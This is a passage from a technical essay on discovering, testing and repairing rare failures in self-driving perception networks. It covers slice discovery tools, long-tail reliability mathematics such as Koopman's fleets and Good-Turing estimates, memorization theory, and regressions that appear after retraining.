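Only 51 percent of the students' hypotheses were correct. The share was 35 percent for random errors, 49 percent for PlaneSpot and 73 percent for Domino, and only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Hypotheses that fit their image group well were no more likely to be correct. Among PlaneSpot and Domino hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60 percent were correct, compared with 61 percent of all hypotheses from those two methods. For 75 percent of the image groups, the three students who saw the images did not all give the same explanation.

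Johnson and colleagues suggest that these results may arise because slice discovery methods look for groups with many errors. Such a method may pick out the images of trains in snow that the detector missed and leave out the ones it found. A person who sees only the failures will naturally blame the snow. The same could happen to an agent that starts from failures, which is why the test on additional images is important.

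*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that lets people revise their hypotheses as they test a model. A user types a description such as "stop sign" and receives matching images from a collection of five billion. The user marks the model's failures, and the tool looks for similar images. A language model also suggests new descriptions. In a 40-person study, participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a version that searched only by the typed description.

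A search that moves toward failures will overstate how common they are, so Gao and colleagues measured the failure rates again on images the participants had not seen. They compared AdaVision's descriptions with captions generated automatically for Domino's clusters. A strong image classifier failed on 28.5 percent of new images that fit AdaVision's descriptions, but only 7 to 9 percent of those that fit Domino's captions. One Domino caption clearly described a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom, but the classifier failed on only 10 percent of new images that matched it.

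Domino did much better in the study by Johnson and colleagues, where people wrote the descriptions and the detector was weaker. The captioning models of 2022 probably explain part of the difference, since between a third and three-fifths of their captions were nonsensical or left out the object. Newer models may write better captions, but these can still name the wrong cause.

### Testing hypotheses about object detectors

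The closest published parallel to Meteor is *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Apple. *GH-ESD* uses a language model to list conditions that might make detection hard, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, and adds hypotheses drawn from descriptions of the images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each hypothesis, from 0 to 1. If a hypothesis is right, errors should become more common as the score rises.

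This check can reject a plausible hypothesis. The hypothesis that the system fails on dumpsters that look like trucks passed, but the one about very distant cars did not, because errors on those cars showed no consistent trend. Cars largely hidden by trees were too rare to support a conclusion.

To evaluate the method, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from about 12,000 images. Three researchers defined 21 kinds of detection failure, and annotators marked the examples of each. Of the ten images that the method ranked highest for each kind, 73 percent were examples of that kind, compared with 63 percent for the best competing method. An automated judge rated 74 percent of the method's 102 hypotheses as relevant to at least one of the 21 kinds. The competing method, which combines tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded," produced 3,666 groups, 36 percent of which were relevant.

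Zhang and colleagues removed stray errors from the benchmark by replacing the detectors' outputs with correct answers everywhere outside the defined kinds of failure. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well the method separates reproducible failures from non-reproducible ones, and it may make chance findings look rarer than they would be on the road. The method performed about equally well with a stricter statistical test and a correction for the number of hypotheses, but those results come from the same cleaned data.

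### When the scenario is drawn to fit the failures

A scenario's failure rate depends on how people describe it, so a company could keep adjusting the description until the rate looks high. Meteor offers some protection because it generates the hypothesis before retrieving the variations. That protection disappears if an agent can rewrite the hypothesis after a disappointing result and test it again on the same images.

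*MLIP Detective* (2026) sets stricter rules for an agent that looks for failures in models of how atoms interact. The agent must record the failure it expects before each test, and must settle one hypothesis before moving to the next. It can reject a hypothesis or pass it on, but only a human expert can confirm it. SubROC instead searches for weak groups in one part of the data and tests their significance on the other.

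Gannamaneni and colleagues limit the descriptions. Safety experts first list the properties that matter, such as a pedestrian's age, clothing color and how much other objects block the view. The algorithm then searches only for combinations of these properties. This makes it harder to tailor a scenario to a few failures, but the search can't find a cause that the experts left out. The number of combinations also grows quickly, so chance findings remain a problem.

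None of these rules determines where the boundary should be. *HiBug2* (2025) points out that failure groups have no ground truth to check against. In one of its experiments, correcting a classifier's errors on white, sitting teddy bears also improved the classifier on groups that shared only the color or only the pose, which suggests that the groups had a common weakness.

Engineers can still compare boundaries by changing one part of the description at a time. In the pedestrian example, they could hide only the legs, then only the head, and then cover both with loose clothing. If the failure rate stays high when only the head is hidden, a scenario limited to hidden legs is too narrow. If the rate drops to its ordinary level, adding those images to the scenario would only lower the scenario's overall failure rate.

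### When the images are generated

Generated variations raise a different doubt, because the network may fail on flaws in the images that real scenes don't have. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, give the most direct evidence on this point. They generated large numbers of images of an object, captioned the ones a classifier got wrong, and generated more images from the captions. They then shortened each caption to the detail that seemed to cause the failures:

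| Object | Failure rate without the detail | Detail added | Failure rate with the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | Green background | 0.64% |
| Fly | 0.48% | On a flower | 4.11% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | In a net | 6.31% |

Flies on flowers were about 500 times as likely as other flies to be mistaken for bees. To check that the image generator had not caused this, Wiles and colleagues repeated the test with 30 images per description from another generator, DALL·E 2. The number of flies classified as bees rose from zero to nine when the description included flowers. With 30 real photographs per description, it rose only from zero to two, and the number of crayfish mistaken for chain-link fences rose from zero to four.

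The result from the second generator is strong, but the photographs add little evidence. If the flower made no difference, both errors would still fall among the flower photographs about a quarter of the time. For the crayfish, the chance is about 6 percent.

Failure rates on generated images also can't be used to estimate rates on real ones. The classifier failed on 8 percent of real test photographs of flies, many times the rate on generated ones, possibly because generators tend to draw typical examples. But the generator also drew some rare variants too often. About 9 percent of the generated crayfish were blue, compared with about one in 10,000 real crayfish. For unambiguous descriptions, the generator drew the wrong object 1.45 percent of the time, more often than the classifier failed on generated images of ordinary flies.

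A sensible control is to generate ordinary scenes with the same tool. If the network misses generated pedestrians even when they are fully visible, the generator may be the problem. If it misses only the half-hidden ones, the hypothesis has better support, though engineers still need real examples to confirm it. Mobileye's May 2026 posts report neither this control nor a check against real examples for Genario.

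### When nobody can name the failure

Wiles and colleagues describe a crayfish image that their classifier mistook for a chain-link fence. They could see the reason at once but could not easily put it into a short caption. New images generated from such a caption might therefore lack whatever caused the error, and the failure would wrongly look non-reproducible.

A search can also find a real cause and miss a stronger one. For Persian cats, it found the green background, which raised the failure rate to 0.64 percent, but the rate was 8.15 percent when Wiles and colleagues placed the cat in snow.

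Engineers can test a failure without describing it in words by collecting images whose embeddings are close to the failed image's. Meteor's index supports this kind of search, and AdaVision combines visual similarity with words. If the network fails on many of these neighbors and they come from different recordings, the failure is reproducible, even if no one can explain it. But the method works only if the embedding captures the feature that causes the failure, because two images can differ in that feature and otherwise look alike. Gannamaneni and colleagues also object that developers who don't know what a group of images has in common won't know what new data to collect.

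Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say the long tail is "enumerable" with the right tools, but Wiles and colleagues say their own search can prove only that failures exist, not that none remain. If no hypothesis explains a failure, engineers should therefore record it as unexplained rather than as a black swan, and test it again when they have better search tools or more recordings.

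## Why fixing rare failures one at a time may not reduce risk

How much safer a car becomes when engineers fix every failure they find depends on how many kinds of failure there are. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk, Koopman (2018), who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, compares two imaginary fleets. Both meet one unsafe "surprise" per million miles, and both drive a billion test miles. Koopman chose that distance because confirming a rate of one critical mishap per 100 million miles takes 300 million to 1 billion miles of testing.

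| | Fleet with 100 kinds of surprise | Fleet with 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of the same kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that appear at least once | Almost certainly all 100 | About 1,000, or 1 percent |
| Average distance between surprises after perfect repairs | Almost certainly no surprises left | 1.01 million miles |

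If there are 100 kinds of surprise, engineers see each kind about ten times in the test and can repair them all. If there are 100,000, nearly every surprise in the test is of a different kind, and engineers who perfectly repair every kind they see remove only 1 percent of the risk.

The same calculation works for any mix of kinds. If kind i arises λᵢ times per mile, the chance that it has not appeared after T miles is e^(−λᵢT). After perfect repairs, the expected failure rate is therefore

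R(T) = Σ λᵢ · e^(−λᵢT)

A fleet with 100 kinds of failure has to drive 230 million miles to cut its failure rate to a tenth, and a fleet with 100,000 kinds has to drive 230 billion.

Koopman does not claim to know which fleet is closer to real traffic. The slide after the two cases is titled "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a post from the same year, is similarly cautious, warning that a heavy tail "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing.

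Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derive a worst case for programs in general. Testing soon exposes a common fault, and a very rare fault adds little risk. The worst fault is in between, with λ = 1/T, and contributes 1/(e·T) to the expected failure rate, where e is about 2.718. N faults therefore contribute at most

R(T) ≤ N / (e · T)

For 100 kinds and a billion miles, this guarantees an average of at least 27 million miles between failures. For 100,000 kinds it guarantees only 27,000 miles, which is below the average the fleet started with and so gives engineers no useful information. Bishop and Bloomfield also describe the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, where testing and correction leave the failure rate unchanged.

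The bound assumes that engineers repair each fault the first time it causes a failure. If they need to see it k times before they can diagnose it, the bound is k times higher. It also assumes that repairing one fault doesn't affect the others, which is doubtful when the repair means retraining a network. A repair could cause new failures or fix related ones that nobody has seen yet.

### Estimating the risk from unseen kinds

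The two fleets have the same mean time between failures during the test, so that figure cannot tell engineers which fleet they have. The number of repeats can. Suppose engineers record n failures and sort them into kinds, and s of these kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published and credited to Alan Turing, is

chance that the next failure is of an unseen kind ≈ s / n

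To see why this works, let qᵢ be the share of all failures that belong to kind i. The expected value of s/n is Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, and the expected share of failures that belong to unseen kinds is Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ. Matching terms in the two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − qᵢ, which is close to 1 for a rare kind.

In the fleet with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 99 percent, which matches the true share of risk from unseen kinds. In the fleet with 100 kinds, there are usually no such surprises, so the estimate is zero.

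Real fleets probably fall between these cases. Suppose a fleet records 200 failures in 10 million miles, or one per 50,000 miles. Engineers sort them into 90 kinds, 60 of which appear only once. The estimated share of failures from kinds not yet recorded is 60/200, or 30 percent. Even if engineers repaired all 90 kinds perfectly, the fleet would still have about one failure per 167,000 miles.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose using the estimate to decide when to release software. They call s/n an upper bound because on average it is never below the true share, but in a single sample it often falls below. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3 percent and the true share 27.7 percent, but the estimate was too low in 47 percent of samples. A company that has to justify a release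 would need one of the stricter bounds statisticians have derived that hold with high probability.

The result also depends on how engineers group the failures. If they treat every failure as its own kind, s/n is 100 percent, and if they put them all under "missed object," it is zero. They also need to count every occurrence, because a bug database that merges duplicates would make each kind look like a single event.

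The estimate also depends on how the sample was drawn. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, a way of testing programs with automatically generated inputs, to estimate the chance that the next input will be of a new type. But, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out, a fuzzer's frequencies reflect how the tool picks inputs, not how people use the program. The same is true of simulated driving scenes. Engineers can use them to find new kinds of failure, but they need failures from ordinary driving to estimate how much risk the unseen kinds carry on the road.

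### Adams's study of IBM software

In a 1984 study of nine large systems over many years of use, Ed Adams of IBM found that failure rates in ordinary software varied widely. *Software Metrics Programs* reports that in each system, about 34 percent of the known faults had a mean time to failure of more than 5,000 years. Fewer than 2 percent had one of less than five years, and those faults caused the frequent failures.

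Suppose a system has 1,000 faults. On one machine, 340 of them each cause a failure at most once in about 5,000 years on average, and 20 each cause one at least once every five years. Together, the 340 rare faults cause at most one failure in about 15 years, while the 20 frequent ones cause at least four a year. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults came from removing a small number of high-rate ones early in a product's life. He also warned that fixes can introduce new errors.

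Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite Adams's figures to explain why debugging brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing each one removes less risk. In their example, a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

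Adams's data support only part of Koopman's argument. They show that very rare faults can be numerous, but those faults caused few of the failures in IBM's systems, so early repairs greatly reduced failures. In Koopman's fleet with 100,000 kinds of failure, even the first repairs make almost no difference to the failure rate. IBM's software would have resembled that fleet only after programmers had removed the frequent faults. A driving system that companies have tested for years may well have reached that stage.

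A fault that is negligible on one machine can matter across a fleet. A million cars that each drive an hour a day accumulate more than 40,000 years of driving every year, so a failure that occurs once in 5,000 years of driving would happen about eight times a year. The evidence is thin, however. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, Jones (2020) calls Adams's data set "tiny" but notes that it is one of the few public data sets that record how much people used the software.

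### Mobileye's signal-to-noise argument

Koopman's fleet with 100,000 kinds of rare failure barely improves because its engineers never see most of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that rare cases are a problem even when they are in the training data, because a network learns them very slowly.

The argument uses a small network and artificial data. Nine in ten training examples belong to one common type. Two labels are equally correct for this type, and each example gets one of them at random. This represents situations where a driver could reasonably merge left or right, but the recording shows only one choice. The rest belong to many rare types, each with one fixed label.

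Consider one rare type that makes up a share p of the examples, and a parameter that the network has to adjust to learn it:

1. Over T training steps, the rare type appears about p · T times. Its label is always the same, so each appearance moves the parameter in the same direction. The total movement, the signal, is proportional to pT.
2. Common examples move the parameter too, up or down depending on their random labels. In a space of d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each update falls along the direction that matters for the rare type. Random steps partly cancel, so T of them add up to only about √T times the size of one. The noise is therefore about √(T/d).
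3. The signal-to-noise ratio is pT / √(T/d) = p · √(T · d). The network learns the rare type reliably only if this is at least about 1, so T must be at least of order 1/(d · p²).

If one type is half as common as another, the network therefore needs four times as many steps to learn it.

To turn this into a statement about overall error, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua rank the rare types by frequency and apply their power law for the tail, i^(−β). Suppose the network has learned all the types before the i-th and none after it. Its error ε is the total probability of the remaining types, which is proportional to i^(1−β). The type it must learn next has a probability proportional to i^(−β), or, in terms of the error, ε^(β/(β−1)). Putting this in place of p gives

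T ∝ 1 / (d · ε^(2β/(β−1))), and therefore ε ∝ T^(−(β−1)/(2β))

For β = 1.25, the exponent is 0.25/2.5, or 0.1. The network would then need about 1,000 times as much data to halve its error, and 10 billion times as much to cut it to a tenth.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare this with large language models, whose error also falls with an exponent below 0.1. The match only weakly supports their explanation, because they chose the value of β that produces it. With β = 2, which they describe as a moderate tail like that of natural language, the exponent would be 0.25.

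### Whether the argument applies to perception

The noise in this derivation comes from common examples with more than one correct label. That describes a system that learns to drive by imitating people reasonably well, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mainly criticize systems of that kind. It describes perception poorly, since people usually agree on what is in front of a car. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list perception tasks among the ways to reduce ambiguity in training. Shashua told TechTime that visual perception can learn from real-world data, while planning needs far more examples.

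If the common labels are unambiguous, a network that has learned the common examples makes almost no further updates on them, and the noise largely disappears. The network then only needs to see the rare type often enough, which takes a number of steps of order 1/p. Repeating the calculation with 1/p gives an exponent of (β−1)/β, twice the earlier one:

| | Data needed to halve the error, ambiguous common labels | Data needed to halve the error, clear labels |
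|---|---|---|
| β = 1.25 | 1,024 times as much | 32 times as much |
| β = 2 | 16 times as much | 4 times as much |

With clear labels, learning is still slow, but only because the examples are rare. The same exponent applies to a fleet whose engineers repair every kind of failure they meet. After T encounters, they will not have met most of the kinds whose probability is below 1/T, and the total probability of those kinds also falls as T^(−(β−1)/β). For perception, then, Mobileye's argument reduces to a version of Koopman's.

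Real perception data, however, include some uncertain or wrong labels, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge; they also mention automatic labeling. If a random share q of the common labels is wrong, the noise falls to about √(q · T/d), and the required number of steps is on the order of q/(d · p²). Suppose a fallen motorcyclist appears in one example in a million and d is 1,000. Ignoring constant factors, the network would need about a billion steps if the common labels were fully ambiguous, 10 million if 1 percent of them were wrong, and a million if all were correct.

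These figures also depend on d. The quadratic requirement, 1/(d · p²), exceeds 1/p only when p is smaller than 1/d. If d were a million, the fallen rider would need only about a million steps even with fully ambiguous labels. But most types in a long tail are rarer than 1/d, so the quadratic requirement is still the larger one for them. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model with β = 1.25 and d = 1,000, the rare types from about the twelfth onward are rarer than 1/d.

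Another gap in the derivation is that the random-walk calculation describes only training before the network's units have specialized, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not show how long that phase lasts. In the ideal solution they construct, the part of the network that recognizes a group of rare types is switched off for common examples. A switched-off unit in this design receives no updates, so common examples would stop adding noise to it.

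There is still a case for concentrating training on rare failures. If engineers raise a scenario's share of the training data from one in a million to one in a thousand, the required number of steps falls a thousandfold, even under the milder 1/p rule. But they have to find or generate the extra examples, and the network has to learn the scenario rather than memorize the examples.

### Whether the tail can be enumerated

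Mobileye and Koopman agree that rare situations vary almost without limit. Mobileye writes of "effectively infinite variation" on the road. When Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the tail enumerable, they mean that the failures fall into scenarios that an agent can name and engineers can work through.

Suppose that in Koopman's fleet with 100,000 kinds of surprise, all of them come from only 100 weaknesses in the network, each of which causes 1,000 kinds. Each weakness produces a failure once per 100 million miles. If one repair removes a whole weakness, this fleet is as easy to fix as his fleet with 100 kinds. The difficulty of fixing a fleet therefore depends more on how many separate repairs it needs than on how many kinds of surprise it encounters.

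Both pessimistic calculations assume that fixing one rare failure doesn't help with others. Koopman treats every surprise as a separate bug. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give their rare types unrelated labels, so learning one gives no information about the next. Real scenes have more in common, so a detector that improves on fallen cyclists will probably improve on fallen motorcyclists too.

Some of Koopman's own examples suggest that perception failures share causes. His 2018 talk shows a detector missing a person next to a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle. In his 2026 essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. That one weakness would cause the system to miss people in raincoats and work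 vests, on many streets and in any weather. Each of these failures also has a short description that an agent like Meteor could find and test.

But Koopman argues in the same essay that there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many edge cases, because ordinary things keep combining in new ways. For example, a car should stop at a permanent stop sign and then continue, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. A network trained on thousands of people, poles and stop signs may still confuse the two situations.

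Thirty yes-or-no properties of a scene can combine in more than a billion ways. If every failure depended on just two of those properties, engineers would have only 1,740 pairs of values to check. If failures depended on three, there would be 32,480 triples, and the number grows quickly as more properties are involved. Nobody has published how many properties a typical perception failure depends on, so the number of combinations alone does not settle whether fixing failures one at a time reduces risk.

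Koopman does not expect companies to solve the problem in the foreseeable future. He says they have spent tens of billions of dollars and learned that they cannot catch every edge case. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether they can catch enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk. He writes that even this is "easily a decade away," if it is possible at all, and that companies depend on remote human assistants in the meantime. This is an experienced engineer's forecast, and his essay does not include measurements of the tail. Koopman also defines an edge case as anything underrepresented in training, so every mistake not caused by faulty equipment counts as one. Under that definition, a steady supply of edge cases shows only that the cars still make mistakes.

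Other companies are similarly divided. Ed Olson, the chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that trying to collect every edge case "doesn't work very well" because new ones keep appearing. His remedy is a system that can reason about situations it has not seen. But he said that general-purpose vision software does "a pretty good job" with odd sights, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball, and that human behavior is harder. Koopman's stop-sign example also depends as much on what the scene means for the driver as on what is in it. The case for collecting edge cases is therefore probably stronger for perception than for driving as a whole.

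A list of scenarios can also be complete by its own standard and still omit situations that occur on the road. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) collects more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from highway recordings. It reports that coverage can reach 100 percent under certain conditions, but leaves the completeness of the recordings to future research. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reviewed tools that generate test scenarios and found that none of them modeled the real world completely. These tools have improved a great deal since then, but it is harder to overcome the review's other objection, that there is no objective line between known and unknown scenarios because each company compares new ones with its own database.

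### Data that would settle the dispute

Engineers could test the enumeration claim without repairing anything by dividing a fleet's failures into an earlier and a later half, naming scenarios using only the earlier half, and counting how many later failures fit one of them. Over a billion miles, about 99 percent of the later failures would fit in Koopman's fleet with 100 kinds of failure, compared with about 0.5 percent in the fleet with 100,000 kinds.

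The engineers would have to keep the same network throughout and count only scenarios that had already passed a test for reproducibility. Otherwise, a description as broad as "a pedestrian in a city" would match many failures. Even then, the test would cover only the failures that somebody noticed. If the network misses a pedestrian who then steps out of the way, the failure may not be recorded.

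If the tail is short enough to work through, the list of failure kinds should level off as mileage grows. If the tail follows the power law with β = 1.25, the number of kinds found grows roughly as T^0.8, so doubling the mileage adds about 74 percent more.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) provides a way to calculate how many recorded scenarios are enough to include, with a chosen confidence, every category above a given frequency. At 95 percent confidence, about 3 million recorded scenarios are enough to include a single category that makes up one scenario in a million. If there were a million categories that rare, including all of them would take about 17 million. Neither figure gives an upper limit on the risk from rarer categories, so engineers would also need the Good–Turing estimate.

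Engineers could test whether failures share causes by retraining the network on a random half of their named scenarios and measuring the failure rate on the other half. If that rate fell, one repair would be fixing more than one scenario, and engineers would need fewer repairs than there are kinds of failure. If it stayed the same, each scenario would need its own repair, as Koopman assumes in the calculation.

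Mobileye is well placed to run these tests because more than 8 million vehicles send it data every day. Its May 2026 posts show a few scenarios that Meteor has found, including double-parked cars and passengers spilling out of a bus. The posts don't include the total number of scenarios Meteor has named, how quickly new ones appear, or what share of new failures fit the existing names.

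## Why retraining on a failure may only memorize it

After engineers name a scenario, they still have to train the network on it. Retraining usually corrects the network's errors on the recordings they add to the training set. Whether it also corrects errors on other variations of the scenario depends on how far the change in the network's behavior extends beyond those recordings.

### A toy example

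Suppose a network gives each image of a fallen rider a margin, a number that is positive if the network detects the rider and negative if it doesn't. Before retraining, every fallen rider has a margin of −0.5. Training on one image raises the margin of any other image by

exp(−d²/2)

where d measures how different the two images are to the network.

For the training image, d is 0, so its margin rises by 1 to 0.5 and the network now detects that rider. The margin for another rider at a distance of 3 rises by only 0.011, so the network still misses that rider. Only images within a distance of about 1.18 gain more than the 0.5 they need, and most of those would be neighboring frames of the same clip.

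Now suppose engineers train on 50 different riders, each at a distance of 3 from a rider the network has never seen. Together they add 0.55 to the new rider's margin, which is enough to detect it. The number of examples needed rises steeply with distance:

| Distance from the new rider | Gain from one example | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 46 |
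| 4 | 0.0003 | 1,491 |

Fifty copies of one clip would help much less, because training changes the network very little once it fits the clip. Varied examples also lose some of their effect, because training on each one helps the network fit the others, which leaves less for them to change. If all the riders are 3 apart and training stops when every training image has a margin of 0.5, the number of examples needed rises from 46 to 90.

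Retraining can also shift the network's output toward "person" on images that contain no one. Suppose the network correctly ignores a crumpled tarpaulin, with a margin of 0.4 in favor of "no person." If the tarpaulin is also at a distance of 3 from each of the 50 riders, training shifts the output for it 0.55 toward "person." That exceeds the margin, so the network now detects a person and the car may brake when no one is there.

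In a real network, one small training step on image x changes the output on image x′ roughly in proportion to ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), where each gradient ∇f lists how strongly each parameter affects the output on that image. Training on one image of a fallen rider therefore helps with another only if the parameters affect the network's outputs on the two images in similar ways, which may not be the case even when both images match the same description.

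In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how such corrections affect the classification of other images. They collected 2,354 photographs that exposed errors in an image classifier, sorted them into 16 groups by type of mistake, such as volleyballs classified as basketballs, and added two groups of AI-generated images. They then corrected the classifier using one image at a time and tested it on the rest of that image's group and on 2,071 unrelated borderline images.

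Most methods corrected the chosen image nearly 100 percent of the time, but none combined a high success rate on the rest of the group with little change elsewhere. Yang and colleagues' method, which selects a small set of parameters to change, achieved the best trade-off and improved further with two or three examples from the same group. It also selected similar parameters for images in the same group, which suggests that those errors shared a cause.

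### When memorizing is useful

Memorizing a rare example can still make a network more accurate. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how much a training method memorizes an example as

P(correct on the example after training with it) − P(correct on the example after training without it)

The value is close to 1 if the network gets the example right only when the example is in the training set.

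Feldman's theory treats each class of images as a mixture of subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed against the sky. When many subpopulations are rare, some appear only once among the n training examples. Such an example may come from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of the data and will probably appear again, or it may be an outlier of a kind that almost never recurs. One example is not enough to tell which, so a network that ignores all such examples loses accuracy on the subpopulations that do recur.

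Feldman calculates the cost for 50,000 subpopulations, with the i-th most common one having a frequency proportional to 1/i, and 50,000 training examples. About 17 percent of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. Each one that the network fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error rate. With ten equally common classes, a network that guesses on these examples gets nine in ten wrong, so its error rate rises by about

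0.17 · 0.9 · 0.47 ≈ 7 percentage points

The lowest achievable error rate in this setting is about 15 percent, so the loss is substantial.

Engineers with a single failed clip face the same uncertainty, so adding a correctly labeled clip to the training set is a sensible default. But the theory assumes that fitting one example improves predictions on the rest of its subpopulation. Feldman notes that subpopulations depend on how the network represents images and need not match categories that people recognize. The category "fallen riders" could include hundreds of subpopulations, and adding one clip might improve predictions on only one of them.

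Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70 percent of the training images, and compared networks that had seen a particular image with those that had not. They found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended this strongly on only one training image.

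When Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in these pairs and retrained, overall accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. On the 888 affected test images, it fell from 72.14 to 45.38 percent. That drop accounts for almost all of the overall loss, so the removed images had done very little for accuracy on the other test images.

The strongest effects were almost always between near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. More than 80 percent of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of those showed very similar objects in unrelated photographs. Memorization therefore helped mainly with new images that closely resembled the memorized ones. A car could likewise detect the next rider who falls in the same position on a similar road, but miss one who falls differently.

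A network's design can help it apply memorized examples to new cases. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add three handwritten digits. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well on combinations it had never seen, while one that processed all three together did much worse. The first design also handled pairs of symbols that had each appeared only once in training, if it had memorized them. A road scene is harder to divide into independent parts, because a fallen rider looks different in glare or behind a car.

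The benefit also depends on correct labels. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* reports that studies of images and language support Feldman's theory, but that memorization can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

### Correct answers from the wrong cue

Memorization also does harm when it lets a network keep a bad rule. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with cows and camels. Suppose 90 percent of the training images show cows on grass or camels on sand, and the background is easier to learn than the animal. The network first learns to judge by the background, which gives the right answer for those images.

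If the network can tell the remaining images apart by details unique to each one, it memorizes them as exceptions and keeps using the background for everything else. Its training loss then falls to zero, so further training doesn't teach it to recognize the animals. Without such details, it can fit the camels on grass only by learning to recognize camels, which also works on new images. Bayat and colleagues prove both outcomes for a simple linear model as the amount of data grows.

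A network that recognizes riders by their upright outline could be retrained on ten clips of fallen riders, memorize those clips, and still miss the next fallen rider.

The new examples can also introduce a cue of their own. If engineers film all 50 fallen riders with the same dummy on the same test track, the network may learn to recognize the track. Participants in the AdaVision study found that a strong image classifier associated kitchen countertops with microwaves so closely that it reported microwaves that weren't there. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a driving system that decides whether to stop by copying the surrounding cars instead of responding to whatever made them stop.

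Engineers can't detect these problems from training accuracy, because it is perfect whether the network has learned the object or the cue. To tell which it has learned, they need to test it on variations that they did not use to make or choose the fix, and in which the cue and the object appear separately. For the test track, these are images of fallen riders on other roads and images of the empty track.

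### Cases the network used to get right

Retraining can also cause regressions, in which a network gets something wrong that it used to get right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these negative flips and measures them with the negative flip rate:

NFR = (inputs the old network got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all test inputs)

An overall error rate can hide new errors caused by retraining. Suppose the old network missed 10 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 8. Retraining may have fixed two misses and caused none, or fixed seven and caused five. In the second case, the negative flip rate is only 0.05 percent, but five of the eight misses are new. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) measures this share by dividing the negative flip rate by the new error rate, which gives 62.5 percent here.

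A common way to add data is to restart from the pretrained network and fine-tune it on the old and new examples together. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that this produces a high negative flip rate in language classifiers, even though the old examples stay in the training set. A negative flip is an input that the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong.

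Many regressions occur on borderline inputs, like the tarpaulin in the toy example. But *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that they can also occur on inputs the network was confident about, for example when it relies on an incidental cue. The study also identifies adding new classes as the most likely cause of regressions in classifiers. Engineers who add a separate "fallen rider" class should check how well the network still detects ordinary riders and pedestrians.

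### Sixteen fixing methods compared

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest measurements of how far fixes generalize and what they break. It reports tests of 16 methods on five image collections. The networks ranged from an 8-layer classifier of handwritten digits to a 249-layer network that sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

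Some earlier studies had used test images to make or choose the fixes, which can make a method look better than it is. You and colleagues instead took any extra data a method needed from a repair set, used a validation set to choose which version of the repaired network to keep, and measured the final results on a separate test set. They ran each method three times on each collection.

The methods fall into three groups:

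- Six methods change the whole network, mostly through retraining or fine-tuning. HUDD, for example, groups failures by the network's internal activity and retrains on similar images. DeepRepair copies the visual style of failed images onto other training images.
- Two methods modify selected layers, using mathematical solvers or verification tools.
- Eight methods look for the individual neurons responsible for the errors and adjust their parameters.

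| What the method changes | Earlier errors corrected | Regressions, as a share of all test images | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Selected layers | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |
| Individual neurons | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |

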